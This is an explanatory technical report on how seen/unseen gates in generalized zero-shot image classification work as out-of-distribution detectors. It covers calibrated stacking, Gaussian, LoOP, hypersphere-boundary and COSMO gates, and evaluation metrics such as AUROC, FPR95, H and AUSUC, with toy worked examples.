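# Seen/unseen gates from generalized zero-shot learning as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs

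## What does a seen/unseen gate decide, and how is a detector judged?

Zero-shot learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recognise classes from descriptions, without any examples of them. A person who knows horses and has read that a zebra looks like a striped horse can recognise the first zebra they see. A zero-shot system does something similar with lists of attributes, text or word vectors (strings of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together). In generalized zero-shot learning (GZSL), a test input may come from a class that had training examples or from one that had only a description, and the system isn't told which. Many GZSL systems therefore contain a gate, a component that decides which of the two groups an input belongs to, or gives a probability for it.

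That decision resembles the one made in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a field concerned with detecting inputs from a source other than the one that produced the training data. Deployed software regularly receives such inputs, and a classifier that doesn't detect them will give them a familiar label, often with high confidence. A GZSL gate is a sort of OOD detector with unusual extra information, the descriptions. How useful it could be outside its own benchmarks depends on what it decides and how people score it.

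### Forty seen animals and ten unseen ones

The usual example is Animals with Attributes, a collection of 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. A table gives each kind a value for each of 85 attributes, such as "brown", "stripes" or "eats fish". Researchers train a model on labelled photographs of 40 of the animals, the seen classes. For the other ten, the unseen classes, the model gets no training photographs, only each animal's row of the attribute table, which is its class description. The model learns from the seen animals how pictures relate to attributes, and can then pick the unseen animal whose row best fits a new picture. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) released a second version, AWA2, with the same animals and attributes but 37,322 freely licensed images. AWA2 remains a standard test, and *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative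 Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) uses it with the same division into 40 and 10.

In ordinary zero-shot learning, every test photograph shows one of the ten unseen animals, and the model chooses among those ten. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) argued in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* that this is unrealistic, because seen classes are often the most common in the real world. In GZSL, test photographs can show any of the 50 animals, and the model chooses among all 50.

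Open-set recognition is a related problem in which the unseen classes have no descriptions. The classifier must name the seen classes correctly and reject everything else. For classification tasks, OOD detection is nearly the same problem. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found that the two fields differ mostly in their conventions for building benchmarks. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers usually take the OOD inputs from a different dataset. A GZSL benchmark looks like an open-set one, because its seen and unseen animals come from the same collection of photographs. But GZSL has a different goal, since the system must also name the unseen class, such as "horse", while a detector only has to reject the input.

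### Why the seen classes win

A zero-shot method can score every class, seen or unseen, so it may not need a gate. The simplest plan is to take the highest of all 50 scores. Chao and colleagues tried this with five methods. Two of them, DAP and IAP, predict attributes and then look up the class. ConSE blends the descriptions of the seen classes that a picture most resembles, which places the picture among the class descriptions. SynC builds a classifier for each unseen class from its description, and they tested two versions with different training objectives. The figures are accuracies in per cent on Animals with Attributes.

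| Method | Unseen animals, 10 unseen choices | Unseen animals, all 50 choices | Seen animals, 40 seen choices | Seen animals, all 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1 | 2.4 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| IAP | 56.3 | 1.7 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| ConSE | 63.7 | 9.5 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| SynC (one-versus-other) | 70.1 | 0.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| SynC-struct | 73.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

SynC-struct's accuracy on unseen animals fell from 73.4% to 0.4% when the seen animals were added to the list of choices. Random guessing among all 50 animals would give 2%. Accuracy on the seen animals barely changed for any of the methods.

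Chao and colleagues' explanation is that the seen-class classifiers never trained on negative examples from the unseen classes, so nothing in training lowers the score for "cow" when the picture shows an unseen class such as a horse. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) points to a further cause in systems that add unseen classes to an existing classifier. Ordinary training sets the weights for the seen classes and a regression from text sets the weights for the unseen ones, so the scores are on different scales.

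The 73.4% probably overstates the method's accuracy. Six of the ten unseen animals in the division then in use (chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus) are also among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. As Xian and colleagues pointed out, researchers routinely took their image features from a network that had already trained on those categories, so the "unseen" animals were not really unseen. They drew up a new division without the overlap and tested SynC on it with a different feature network. SynC scored 54.0% on unseen animals when choosing among those ten and 8.9% when choosing among all 50, a smaller drop than on the old division but still a very large one. With all 50 to choose from, it scored 87.3% on seen animals.

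Ten years later, the bias is smaller but remains. *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) notes that most published methods still do worse on unseen classes than on seen ones. The exception is on SUN, a set of 717 kinds of scene, of which 645 are seen and 72 unseen. The paper's own method gets 74.2% on the unseen classes of CUB, a set of 200 bird species, and its combined score implies about 78% on the seen ones, a gap of about 4 points. The gap is wider in handwriting recognition, where thousands of words may differ from each other by one letter. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (Chew, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) starts from an established system with 93% accuracy on seen words and 77% on unseen ones.

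### The gate and its two experts

A gate divides the problem between two classifiers. The seen expert handles only the 40 seen animals, and the unseen expert, an ordinary zero-shot model, handles only the ten unseen ones. The gate decides from the input which expert's prediction to use. The two experts' scores don't need to be comparable, so the unseen classes no longer have to outscore the seen ones, which they were failing to do.

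A hard gate picks one expert and ignores the other. Chew and colleagues do this for handwriting, and Heyden and colleagues use a very simple version that goes with whichever expert is more confident. A soft gate runs both experts and weights them. Atzmon and Chechik (2018), in *Adaptive Confidence Smoothing for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, write the weighting as the law of total probability:

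p(y) = p(y|seen)p(seen) + p(y|unseen)p(unseen)

Here y is a class, p(seen) is the gate's probability that the input is from a seen class, and p(unseen) is 1 − p(seen). Each class is either seen or unseen, so one of the two terms is always zero.

In an invented example, the gate gives p(seen) = 0.55 for a photograph of a horse, an unseen class. The seen expert's best guess is "cow" at 0.40, and the unseen expert gives "horse" 0.90. A hard gate uses only the seen expert and answers "cow". A soft gate weights both experts' scores, giving cow 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and horse 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.41, so it correctly answers "horse".

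Soft weighting can also do worse than a hard gate. Suppose the photograph shows a cow from behind, p(seen) is 0.60, and the seen expert gives "cow" 0.50. The unseen expert has no cow among its ten classes, and classifiers tend to be confident about inputs they have no correct answer for, so it may well give "horse" 0.95. Soft weighting then gives horse 0.38 and cow 0.30, while the hard gate would have used the seen expert and answered "cow". Atzmon and Chechik tested a basic gate and got mixed results. On a combined score for seen and unseen accuracy (H, defined below), soft weighting beat the hard choice by 37.3 to 35.1 on SUN and by 46.8 to 44.6 on CUB, but lost by 57.7 to 58.3 on the animals. They then added a correction for overconfident experts.

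Even a system with no separate gate has one implicitly. Chao and colleagues' fix, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from every seen-class score before taking the highest. They showed that this is equivalent to a hard gate that labels an input as seen only if its best seen-class score exceeds its best unseen-class score by more than γ. Taking the highest of all 50 unadjusted scores is the same gate with γ set to zero, which works very badly.

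### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Suppose the animal classifier is given a picture of a horse, a picture of a platypus and a charcoal sketch of a cow. All three differ from its training photographs, and each needs a different response.

The horse is an unseen class with a description, and the right answer is "horse". The platypus is an unlisted class, meaning the model has neither examples nor a description of it, so the right answer is "none of these". The sketch is an appearance shift, a known class shown in a new way, and the right answer is still "cow". A two-way gate can route the horse and the sketch correctly, but it has no correct route for the platypus, because either expert will assign it a name from its own list.

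In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) call classes with side-information but no training examples "unknown known classes", and classes with neither "unknown unknown classes". The unseen classes in GZSL tests are all of the first kind, while open-set tests contain the second. A detector's good score on one type of test is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on the other.

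Researchers have had more trouble with the distinction between a new class and a new appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no category for bicycles, while familiar objects photographed at night are a covariate shift. Whether a detector should flag the night-time pictures depends on its purpose. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark, counts them as familiar because a blurry dog is still a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticized the field's lack of consensus, as some researchers excluded such images from their tests while others counted them as OOD. Yang and colleagues would treat them as familiar for most tasks, but not for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where a system should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training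 data.

In practice, detectors confuse new classes with shifted images of known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection algorithms of the time and found that none could reject a large share of new classes without also rejecting a large share of shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Image-text models have changed the definition again. CLIP, the best known, learned from an enormous number of captioned images, so asking whether a photograph falls outside its training data is nearly pointless. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, report that researchers working with CLIP now call an image OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. In this report's terms, such an image belongs to an unlisted class.

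### Scoring a gate on six photographs

Four measures recur in this literature, and a toy example with six photographs is enough to compute them all. The gate gives each photograph a novelty score, which here is the probability it assigns to the photograph showing an unseen class.

| Photograph | Group | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | seen | 0.05 |
| Zebra | seen | 0.10 |
| Antelope | seen | 0.30 |
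| Horse | unseen | 0.20 |
| Dolphin | unseen | 0.25 |
| Seal | unseen | 0.45 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unseen input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen seen one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Here, the three unseen and three seen animals form nine pairs. The seal scores higher than all three seen animals, while the horse and the dolphin each score higher than the cow and the zebra but lower than the antelope. The unseen animal therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

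**FPR95** is the share of unseen inputs that the gate accepts as seen when the threshold accepts 95% of seen inputs. Lower is better. With only three seen photographs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.30. At that threshold the gate also accepts the horse and the dolphin, so FPR95 is 67%. Setting this threshold requires only seen examples, which are always available.

Papers use the same name for two versions of this metric, which differ in which side they hold at 95%. Atzmon and Chechik use the version above, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *What Information Matters?* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and measures the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. On the six photographs, that version gives 33%, since only the antelope is flagged by mistake. AUROC is the same either way.

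**H**, the harmonic mean, measures the performance of the whole system, including the experts. It is 2SU/(S+U), where S and U are the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. Xian and colleagues chose it over the plain average because a high S alone can make the plain average high. SynC, for example, has an S of 87.3% and a U of 8.9%, which give a plain average of 48.1% but a harmonic mean of 16.2%. Xian and colleagues also compute accuracy for each class separately, then average over classes to get S and U. AWA2 has 1,645 images of horses and 100 of moles, so without that step a model that was accurate mainly on horses would score very well.

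Computing H requires a threshold. If both experts are always right about their own animals and the gate sends everything with a score above 0.15 to the unseen expert, all three unseen animals and two of the three seen ones are classified correctly, so U = 1, S = 0.67 and H = 0.80. If the unseen expert instead mistakes the dolphin for a seal, U and H both drop to 0.67, but AUROC stays at 0.78 because it measures only the gate.

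**AUSUC**, the area under the seen-unseen accuracy curve, does not depend on a single threshold. Chao and colleagues trace the curve by varying γ from one extreme to the other and plotting S against U at each setting. With perfect experts, only the gate can make mistakes, so the AUSUC for the six photographs equals the AUROC, 0.78. With the dolphin error, the AUSUC falls to 0.56.

### Ranking, thresholds and probabilities

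Suppose the antelope's score were 0.15 instead of 0.30. Every unseen animal would then score higher than every seen one, and AUROC would be a perfect 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the most natural choice for a probability, the gate would send all six photographs to the seen expert, so U and H would both be zero. To separate the seen animals from the unseen ones, the threshold would have to be between 0.15 and 0.20.

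SynC-struct was in roughly this position. After retuning the method for AUSUC, Chao and colleagues measured an area of 0.583 on the animals. An area that large requires unseen accuracy to reach at least 58% somewhere along the curve, compared with 0.4% when γ was zero.

The same problem arises with other kinds of detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, found that AUROC, false alarms at a fixed threshold and speed of detection agreed on easy anomalies but diverged on hard ones. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), on visual defects and other anomalies, notes that a detector can raise too many false alarms at high recall, be poorly calibrated or have a threshold that doesn't transfer to new data, whatever its AUROC. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare unseen inputs are, which matters a good deal once a threshold is in use.

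Calibration is a stricter requirement than a good threshold, because the stated probabilities must match observed frequencies. Of all the inputs to which the gate gives a 0.30 chance of being unseen, about 30% should be unseen. In the table of six, the stated probabilities average 0.23, but half of the photographs show unseen animals. AUROC does not reflect this mismatch because it depends only on the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every score were halved. Some detection scores are not designed to be calibrated. Yang and colleagues give the example of ODIN, an early OOD detector that rescales a classifier's outputs to separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs as far as possible, so its scores may no longer be meaningful as confidences.

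A hard gate can work with inaccurate probabilities if its threshold is in the right place, but a soft gate multiplies them into the final class probabilities. At p(unseen) = 0.20, the horse in the table can receive at most 0.20 even if the unseen expert is certain, and any seen animal to which the seen expert gives more than 0.25 will score higher. Correcting the gate's probabilities directly would require a sample of unseen animals to compare them with, which a GZSL system by definition does not have.

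## How can a gate be built from seen classes alone?

A gate trained only on seen classes has no examples of unseen ones, so it usually models where the seen classes lie in a feature space and treats any input outside those regions as unseen. Two systems, from 2013 and 2020, show how this works and where it fails.

### One Gaussian per seen class

Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, described an early gate of this kind. Their system first turns each image into a list of 12,800 numbers. A linear map θ then takes that list to a point in a 50-dimensional space of word vectors, which an earlier language model had learned from Wikipedia. Training chooses θ to minimise

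J(θ) = Σ_y Σ_i ‖w_y − θx_i‖²

This is the total squared distance between the mapped images x_i of each seen class y and that class's word vector w_y. Minimizing it moves pictures of dogs close to the word vector for "dog".

Pictures of an unseen class go through the same map. When "cat" is unseen, cat pictures land close to "dog" and "horse" and far from "ship", but most of them are not as close to "dog" as real dog pictures are. The gate relies on that difference. Around each seen word vector, Socher and colleagues put an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread σ_y in every direction, so that its contours are spheres. They add these up, weighting each by the class's frequency P(y):

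p(x) = Σ_y P(y) N(θx; w_y, σ_y² I)

The gate classifies an image as unseen if p(x) is below a threshold T. An isotropic covariance matrix limits overfitting because it has only one value to estimate per class, whereas a full matrix would have 1,275.

This is a hard gate with two experts behind it. The seen expert is an ordinary classifier that uses the original 12,800 numbers. The unseen expert works in the word space and in effect picks the unseen class whose word vector is nearest to the image. The method uses the names of the unseen classes only after the gate has made its decision.

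A single threshold T that suits a compact class could reject every image of a more varied one. In 50 dimensions, the peak height of an isotropic Gaussian is proportional to σ^−50, so a class with twice the spread has a peak about 10^15 times lower. In the NeurIPS version later that year, Socher and colleagues gave each class its own threshold, low enough to accept a chosen fraction of the training images. An image counts as unseen only if it falls below every class's threshold. They also replaced the linear map with a two-layer network, which raised accuracy among six unseen classes from 42.2% to 52.7% in a larger test.

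### CIFAR-10 with two classes removed

CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with 5,000 training images of each. Socher and colleagues removed two classes from training, treated them as unseen, and repeated this with different pairs.

With cat and truck removed, the seen expert classified 82.5% of seen-class images correctly when it handled all of them. The unseen expert could tell cats from trucks about 90% of the time. The gate sent each image to one of the two experts, and no threshold kept both accuracies close to these figures. At the threshold that gave 70% accuracy on seen classes, accuracy on unseen classes was between 15% and 30%, depending on the class. Guessing among all ten classes would give 10%. If the unseen expert correctly classified about 90% of the images it received, a final accuracy of 30% means that the gate sent it only a third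 of the unseen images.

Whether this beats having no gate depends on the metric. The test set has the same number of images from each class, so sending everything to the seen expert would get 0.8 × 82.5% = 66% of all images right. A gate with 70% accuracy on seen classes and 30% on unseen ones gets 62%. But its harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy is 42%, compared with zero without a gate.

The worst pair to remove was cat and dog, which the unseen expert then told apart at close to chance level. This test contained only unseen images and sent them all to the unseen expert, so the gate did not cause the errors. They came from the map, because none of the other eight classes was similar enough for it to learn where cats and dogs should go. When cat and truck were removed instead, the map could learn from dogs and cars.

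The unseen expert needs each unseen class to have a close relative among the seen classes, but that similarity makes the gate's task harder. If dogs are a seen class and cats are unseen, the gate may accept a cat that lands near the dogs as a dog.

The word space did help the gate. Of the 100 images that the gate rated most likely to come from unseen classes, 12% belonged to seen classes, compared with 78% when Socher and colleagues fitted the same Gaussians to the original image features.

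Xian and colleagues later tested the method with and without its gate, using features from a modern deep network. On Animals with Attributes, the gate raised unseen accuracy from 0.9% to 8.4% and lowered seen accuracy by less than a percentage point. On CUB, where every class is a bird, the gate lowered unseen accuracy from 7.2% to 4.7% and raised seen accuracy from 49.8% to 60.1%.

### Local outlier probability

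The Gaussian gate gives a yes or a no, and a soft gate needs a probability. As an alternative, Socher and colleagues adapted local outlier probability (LoOP), which Kriegel and colleagues had introduced in 2009. It compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, so it doesn't need to assume that classes are spherical. Van Stein, van Leeuwen and Bäck (2016), in *Local Subspace-Based Outlier Detection using Global Neighbourhoods*, set out the calculation:

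1. Find the k nearest neighbours of the point and take the root mean square of its distances to them.
2. Do the same for each of those neighbours, and average the results.
3. Divide the first number by the second and subtract 1. The result, PLOF, is 0 for a point as crowded as its neighbours and 0.5 for one that is 50% more isolated.
4. Compute nPLOF, which is λ times the standard deviation of PLOF across the data, taking its mean as zero. λ is usually 3.
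5. The probability is max{0, erf(PLOF / (nPLOF × √2))}, where erf is the Gauss error function, which here turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1.

If the standard deviation is 0.2, nPLOF is 0.6. A point with a PLOF of 0.5 then gets a probability of 0.60, and one with a PLOF of 0.1 gets 0.13.

Socher and colleagues used k = 20 and took neighbours only from the training images. If they had included test images, a batch of cat pictures in the test set would have been each other's neighbours, and none would have looked isolated. Their formula leaves out the √2, and this omission would change the 0.60 to 0.76. The denominator in step 3 also contains a mistake, which a reviewer pointed out in the published NeurIPS reviews but which remains in the final paper.

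LoOP was very conservative. Many cat pictures land among the seen images, where they have plenty of neighbours, so they get low outlier probabilities and the gate treats most of them as seen. The paper reports conflicting results for overall accuracy. Its table has the Gaussian gate ahead by 74.25% to 65.31%, but its text and graph put LoOP ahead by roughly 66% to 59%. In their reply to the reviewers, the authors admitted giving the Gaussian gate an "unfair" advantage by tuning its threshold on a development set, and said they had fixed this for the final version. The table may predate the fix. LoOP's 65% or 66% is about what the system would have scored with no gate.

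The output depends only on how the seen images are spread out, so it would be the same whether 10% or 90% of incoming images were unseen. It is therefore also not a probability in the sense a soft gate requires.

### A boundary on a sphere

Chen, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *A Boundary Based Out-of-Distribution Classifier for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, built their gate in a space they trained for the purpose. One network maps image features to points on a unit hypersphere in 128 dimensions, and a second maps attribute lists to the same hypersphere. Every point is at distance 1 from the origin, so points differ only in direction, and the cosine of the angle between two points measures their similarity. The cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

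Both networks are variational auto-encoders. In each, an encoder maps the input to a probability distribution on the sphere, roughly a Gaussian wrapped around it, and a decoder reconstructs the input from a point drawn from that distribution. The networks are trained to reconstruct their inputs accurately, match an image's distribution to that of its class's attributes, reconstruct the image from the attributes' point and the attributes from the image's point, and classify the seen classes correctly.

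Chen and colleagues accept that the last of these may weaken the links between seen and unseen classes, which would help an unseen expert. But it also makes unseen images less likely to land in the seen regions, and on CUB it raised the gate's AUROC from chance level to about 75%. The weaker links don't affect their unseen experts, which generate artificial image features from the descriptions of the unseen classes and train a classifier on those features instead of using this space.

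The gate itself takes three steps:

1. The centre of a seen class is the mean direction that the attribute network gives for its description.
2. The boundary is a cosine η, set so that a chosen share γ of the class's training images have a cosine of at least η with the centre.
3. For a test image, the gate finds the nearest centre and compares the cosine with that class's η. If the cosine is lower, the image is unseen.

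An invented example on a circle illustrates the rule, with the cow centre at 0° and the zebra centre at 60°. With γ = 95%, 19 of 20 training cows are within 40° of their centre, so the cow boundary is cos 40° = 0.77. Zebras look more alike, so 19 of 20 training zebras are within 15° of their centre, and the zebra boundary is cos 15° = 0.97. The three test photographs are at 150°, 50° and 35°.

| Photograph | Cosine with cow centre | Cosine with zebra centre | Nearest centre's boundary | Gate's answer |
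|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin (unseen) | −0.87 | 0.00 | 0.97 (zebra) | unseen |
| Horse (unseen) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 (zebra) | seen |
| Cow from behind (seen) | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 (zebra) | unseen |

The dolphin is far from both classes, so the gate correctly classifies it as unseen. The horse falls inside the zebra region, so the gate sends it to the seen expert, which has no "horse" label to assign. Tightening the zebra boundary would exclude the horse but also reject more zebras.

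The third step wrongly rejects the cow image. The image is inside the cow region, but the zebra centre is nearer, so the gate checks only the zebra boundary, and the image falls outside it. The 2013 rule with one threshold per class would have accepted the image, because that rule rejects only images that fail every class's threshold.

The share γ holds for the training images but may not hold for new images of the same classes. Chen and colleagues blame this for the gate's weak results on CUB and the scene dataset SUN, where seen-class test images differed considerably from the training images. Both datasets also had too few examples to place the boundaries accurately. SUN has 14,340 images, or 20 per class before any are set aside for testing, so a 95% boundary depends on a single photograph.

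Recent gates measure distance from the seen classes in other ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely Simple Out-of-distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-shot Learning*, separate seen from unseen videos using a classifier's raw class scores and feature space, without training a separate detector. *SMETA-ZSL* (2026), on classifying threats, measures how many standard deviations the highest seen-class similarity is above the average seen-class similarity. It chooses the threshold that maximises H on validation data, which requires some classes to stand in for unseen ones, so even here the threshold doesn't come from seen classes alone.

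### When unseen classes land inside the seen regions

All of these gates assume that unseen classes fall outside the regions of the seen ones, but training on seen classes doesn't guarantee this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by fitting Gaussians to the network's features and measuring the distance to the nearest class. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had only needed features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those with cats, so the two animals overlapped in feature space.

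Better-shaped regions reduce errors, but the gate can still accept many inputs from unseen classes that resemble the seen ones. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, started from a widely used detector with one Gaussian per class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. They found that the lengths of feature vectors vary far more than such Gaussians allow, so they rescaled every vector to length 1, which puts the features on a sphere, as in Chen and colleagues' gate. Across 44 ImageNet models, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On three models they report in detail, FPR95 was 1% to 3% for nature photographs from iNaturalist, but 47% to 63% for SSB-hard, a collection of classes that resemble ImageNet's own.

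Other papers change the shape of the region. *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) draws an irregular contour round each class using the distances of its training images. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) gives each class several centres, with more for varied classes. A region that fits the zebra images more closely can exclude a horse image that lies in a gap between them, but not one that is mixed in with them.

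Larger models reduce the overlap between familiar and OOD features slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two, using OOD labels that a real detector lacks. Even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes.

Even a gate with a perfect model of the seen classes can let in more unseen inputs than one that also uses information about the unseen classes, as another of their examples shows. Seen inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unseen inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A gate built only from the seen curve rejects inputs that are improbable under it, whether they fall to the left or the right. To accept 95% of seen inputs, it accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, which lets in 48% of unseen inputs. A gate that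 also used the fact that unseen inputs lie to the right could accept everything below 1.64 and let in only 36%. The descriptions of the unseen classes might supply that direction. Calibrated stacking does compare seen scores with unseen ones, but the gates of 2013 and 2020 don't use the descriptions to make their decisions.

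## How does a gate use descriptions of the unseen classes?

If horses are an unseen class and zebras a seen one, a photograph of a horse may lie close to zebras in feature space but still match the description of a horse better than that of a zebra. A gate that models only the seen classes can't make that comparison. The four gates below, published between 2016 and 2022, all use descriptions of the unseen classes, but they differ in how much information about those classes they need before deployment.

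### Calibrated stacking as a gate

Calibrated stacking lowers every seen-class score by a constant γ before taking the highest. If f_c(x) is the score that a zero-shot method gives class c for an input x, Chao and colleagues' rule is:

ŷ = argmax_c ( f_c(x) − γ · 1[c is seen] )

The bracket equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. A very large γ sends every input to the unseen classes, and a very negative γ sends every input to the seen ones. Its equivalence to a hard gate follows in three steps:

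1. Subtracting the same number from every seen score leaves their order unchanged, so the best seen class stays the same. Its original score is max f_s, and the best unseen class has the score max f_u.
2. The overall winner must be one of these two classes. It is the unseen one exactly when max f_u > max f_s − γ.
3. Moving max f_s to the left gives max f_u − max f_s > −γ.

The left-hand side is a novelty score and −γ is its threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold get the best label from the unseen list, and the rest get the best label from the seen list, as with a hard gate and two experts.

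Suppose a horse photograph scores 2.1 for "zebra", its best seen class, and 1.6 for "horse". Its novelty score is −0.5. When γ is 0, the threshold is 0 and the answer is "zebra". When γ is 0.8, the threshold drops to −0.8 and the answer is "horse". A cow photograph that scores 2.9 for "cow" and 1.5 for "horse" has a novelty score of −1.4, so it keeps its correct label under both settings.

The equivalence holds only when the system returns a single label. If it returns its five best guesses, a hard gate takes all five from one list, while calibrated stacking can take some from each.

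Chao and colleagues compared this rule with the Gaussian and LoOP gates from 2013, using the same five zero-shot methods with each. The figures are AUSUC scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Animals: calibrated stacking | Animals: Gaussian | Animals: LoOP | CUB: calibrated stacking | CUB: Gaussian | CUB: LoOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 0.366 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.194 | 0.122 | 0.137 |
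| IAP | 0.394 | 0.307 | 0.287 | 0.199 | 0.129 | 0.145 |
| ConSE | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| SynC (one-versus-other) | 0.568 | 0.420 | 0.378 | 0.336 | 0.191 | 0.209 |
| SynC-struct | 0.583 | 0.424 | 0.373 | 0.356 | 0.199 | 0.224 |

Calibrated stacking won every comparison here and on SUN. Chao and colleagues explain that zero-shot methods learn to tell classes apart, while the Gaussian and LoOP gates model the seen classes as a whole and may lose the differences between them. But the older gates also took their novelty scores from a separate network that maps images into the description space, whereas calibrated stacking used each method's own class scores. Some of the gap may come from that network, and not from the older gates' lack of a comparison with unseen classes.

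Chao and colleagues tune a method without images from unseen classes by splitting the seen classes into five groups, training on four, and treating the fifth as unseen. They repeat this until each group has been treated as unseen once. The same procedure can also be used to choose γ. They also mention choosing γ by assuming in advance what share of inputs will come from unseen classes.

Better descriptions help a great deal. In one test on CUB, Chao and colleagues replaced each species' attributes with the average of its image features, which a real system wouldn't have for unseen classes. AUSUC rose from 0.34 to 0.54, close to the 0.59 of a classifier trained on labelled images of every species. AUSUC depends on both the gate's errors and the experts', so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

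The method is still used ten years later. *MADS* (2025) and *SkeletonContext* (2026) both apply it when classifying test inputs. *MADS* matches images to text documents about each class, and *SkeletonContext* recognises human actions from the positions of body joints.

### Learning from the experts' confidence: COSMO

Calibrated stacking uses only the best score from each list of classes, while Atzmon and Chechik's system, COSMO, uses more of the experts' output. Each expert produces softmax scores, which are probabilities that add up to 1 across its classes. An expert tends to distribute these probabilities differently when the correct class isn't on its list, and the gate learns to detect the difference.

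It needs examples of unseen classes to learn from, so Atzmon and Chechik make some seen classes play that part. On Animals with Attributes they divide the 40 seen animals into 27 that train the experts and 13 held-out ones. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Train the seen expert on the 27 animals. Train the unseen expert, a zero-shot model, on the same animals and give it the descriptions of the 13.
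2. Run both experts on images of the 13 and on fresh images of the 27.
3. From each expert, keep the K highest softmax scores, sort them from high to low and discard the class names.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by an S-shaped curve, that predicts from these numbers whether the image shows one of the 27.

Sorting the scores lets the gate work with new classes. The unseen expert has 13 outputs during training and ten, for different animals, in the final system. Each of the gate's weights is tied to a rank, such as the second-highest score, rather than to a particular animal, so it still applies when the classes change. K is small, so the gate has only about 10 to 50 weights to fit to thousands of images and can memorise little about the held-out classes. Atzmon and Chechik also tried an existing method that trains an ensemble of networks on left-out classes. It overfitted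 those classes, and on other unseen classes it did no better than a threshold on the highest softmax score.

The gate then turns the logistic regression's score z into a probability:

p(seen) = σ( g(z − b) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The bias b is the score at which the gate gives 0.5. The gain g controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5 as the score moves away from b. A very large gain makes the gate hard, and a gain of zero makes it return 0.5 for everything. Atzmon and Chechik search for the values of b and g that give the highest H on validation images. H measures only whether the labels are correct, so this step doesn't ensure that 60% of the images with p(seen) = 0.60 belong to seen classes.

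COSMO's other addition deals with experts that are confident about inputs they have no correct label for. It blends each expert's output with a uniform distribution, and blends in more of it when the gate gives that expert's group a low probability. For the unseen expert, with n unseen classes, the formula is

p′(y|unseen) = p(unseen) p(y|unseen) + (1 − p(unseen)) / n

The seen expert's outputs are smoothed in the same way, using p(seen) and the number of seen classes. The smoothed values then go into the usual soft combination.

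Plain soft weighting labelled the cow photographed from behind "horse". Suppose that for this photo the seen expert's three highest scores are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, the unseen expert's are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.01, and the logistic regression turns these six numbers into z = 0.30. With b = 0.10 and g = 2, p(seen) is σ(0.4), or 0.60.

| Step | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.50 | 0.95 |
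| Gate's probability for the expert's group | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Combined, without smoothing | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Expert's probability after smoothing | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Combined, with smoothing | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Smoothing corrects the label, but only by a small margin. Apart from the small uniform term, it multiplies each expert's probability by the gate's probability twice instead of once, which gives the gate more influence even when the gate is wrong. If a horse photograph gets 0.40 for "cow", 0.90 for "horse" and a mistaken p(seen) of 0.65, plain soft weighting still labels it correctly, with 0.32 for "horse" and 0.26 for "cow". Smoothing changes the scores to 0.13 for "horse" and 0.17 for "cow", so the photograph is mislabelled.

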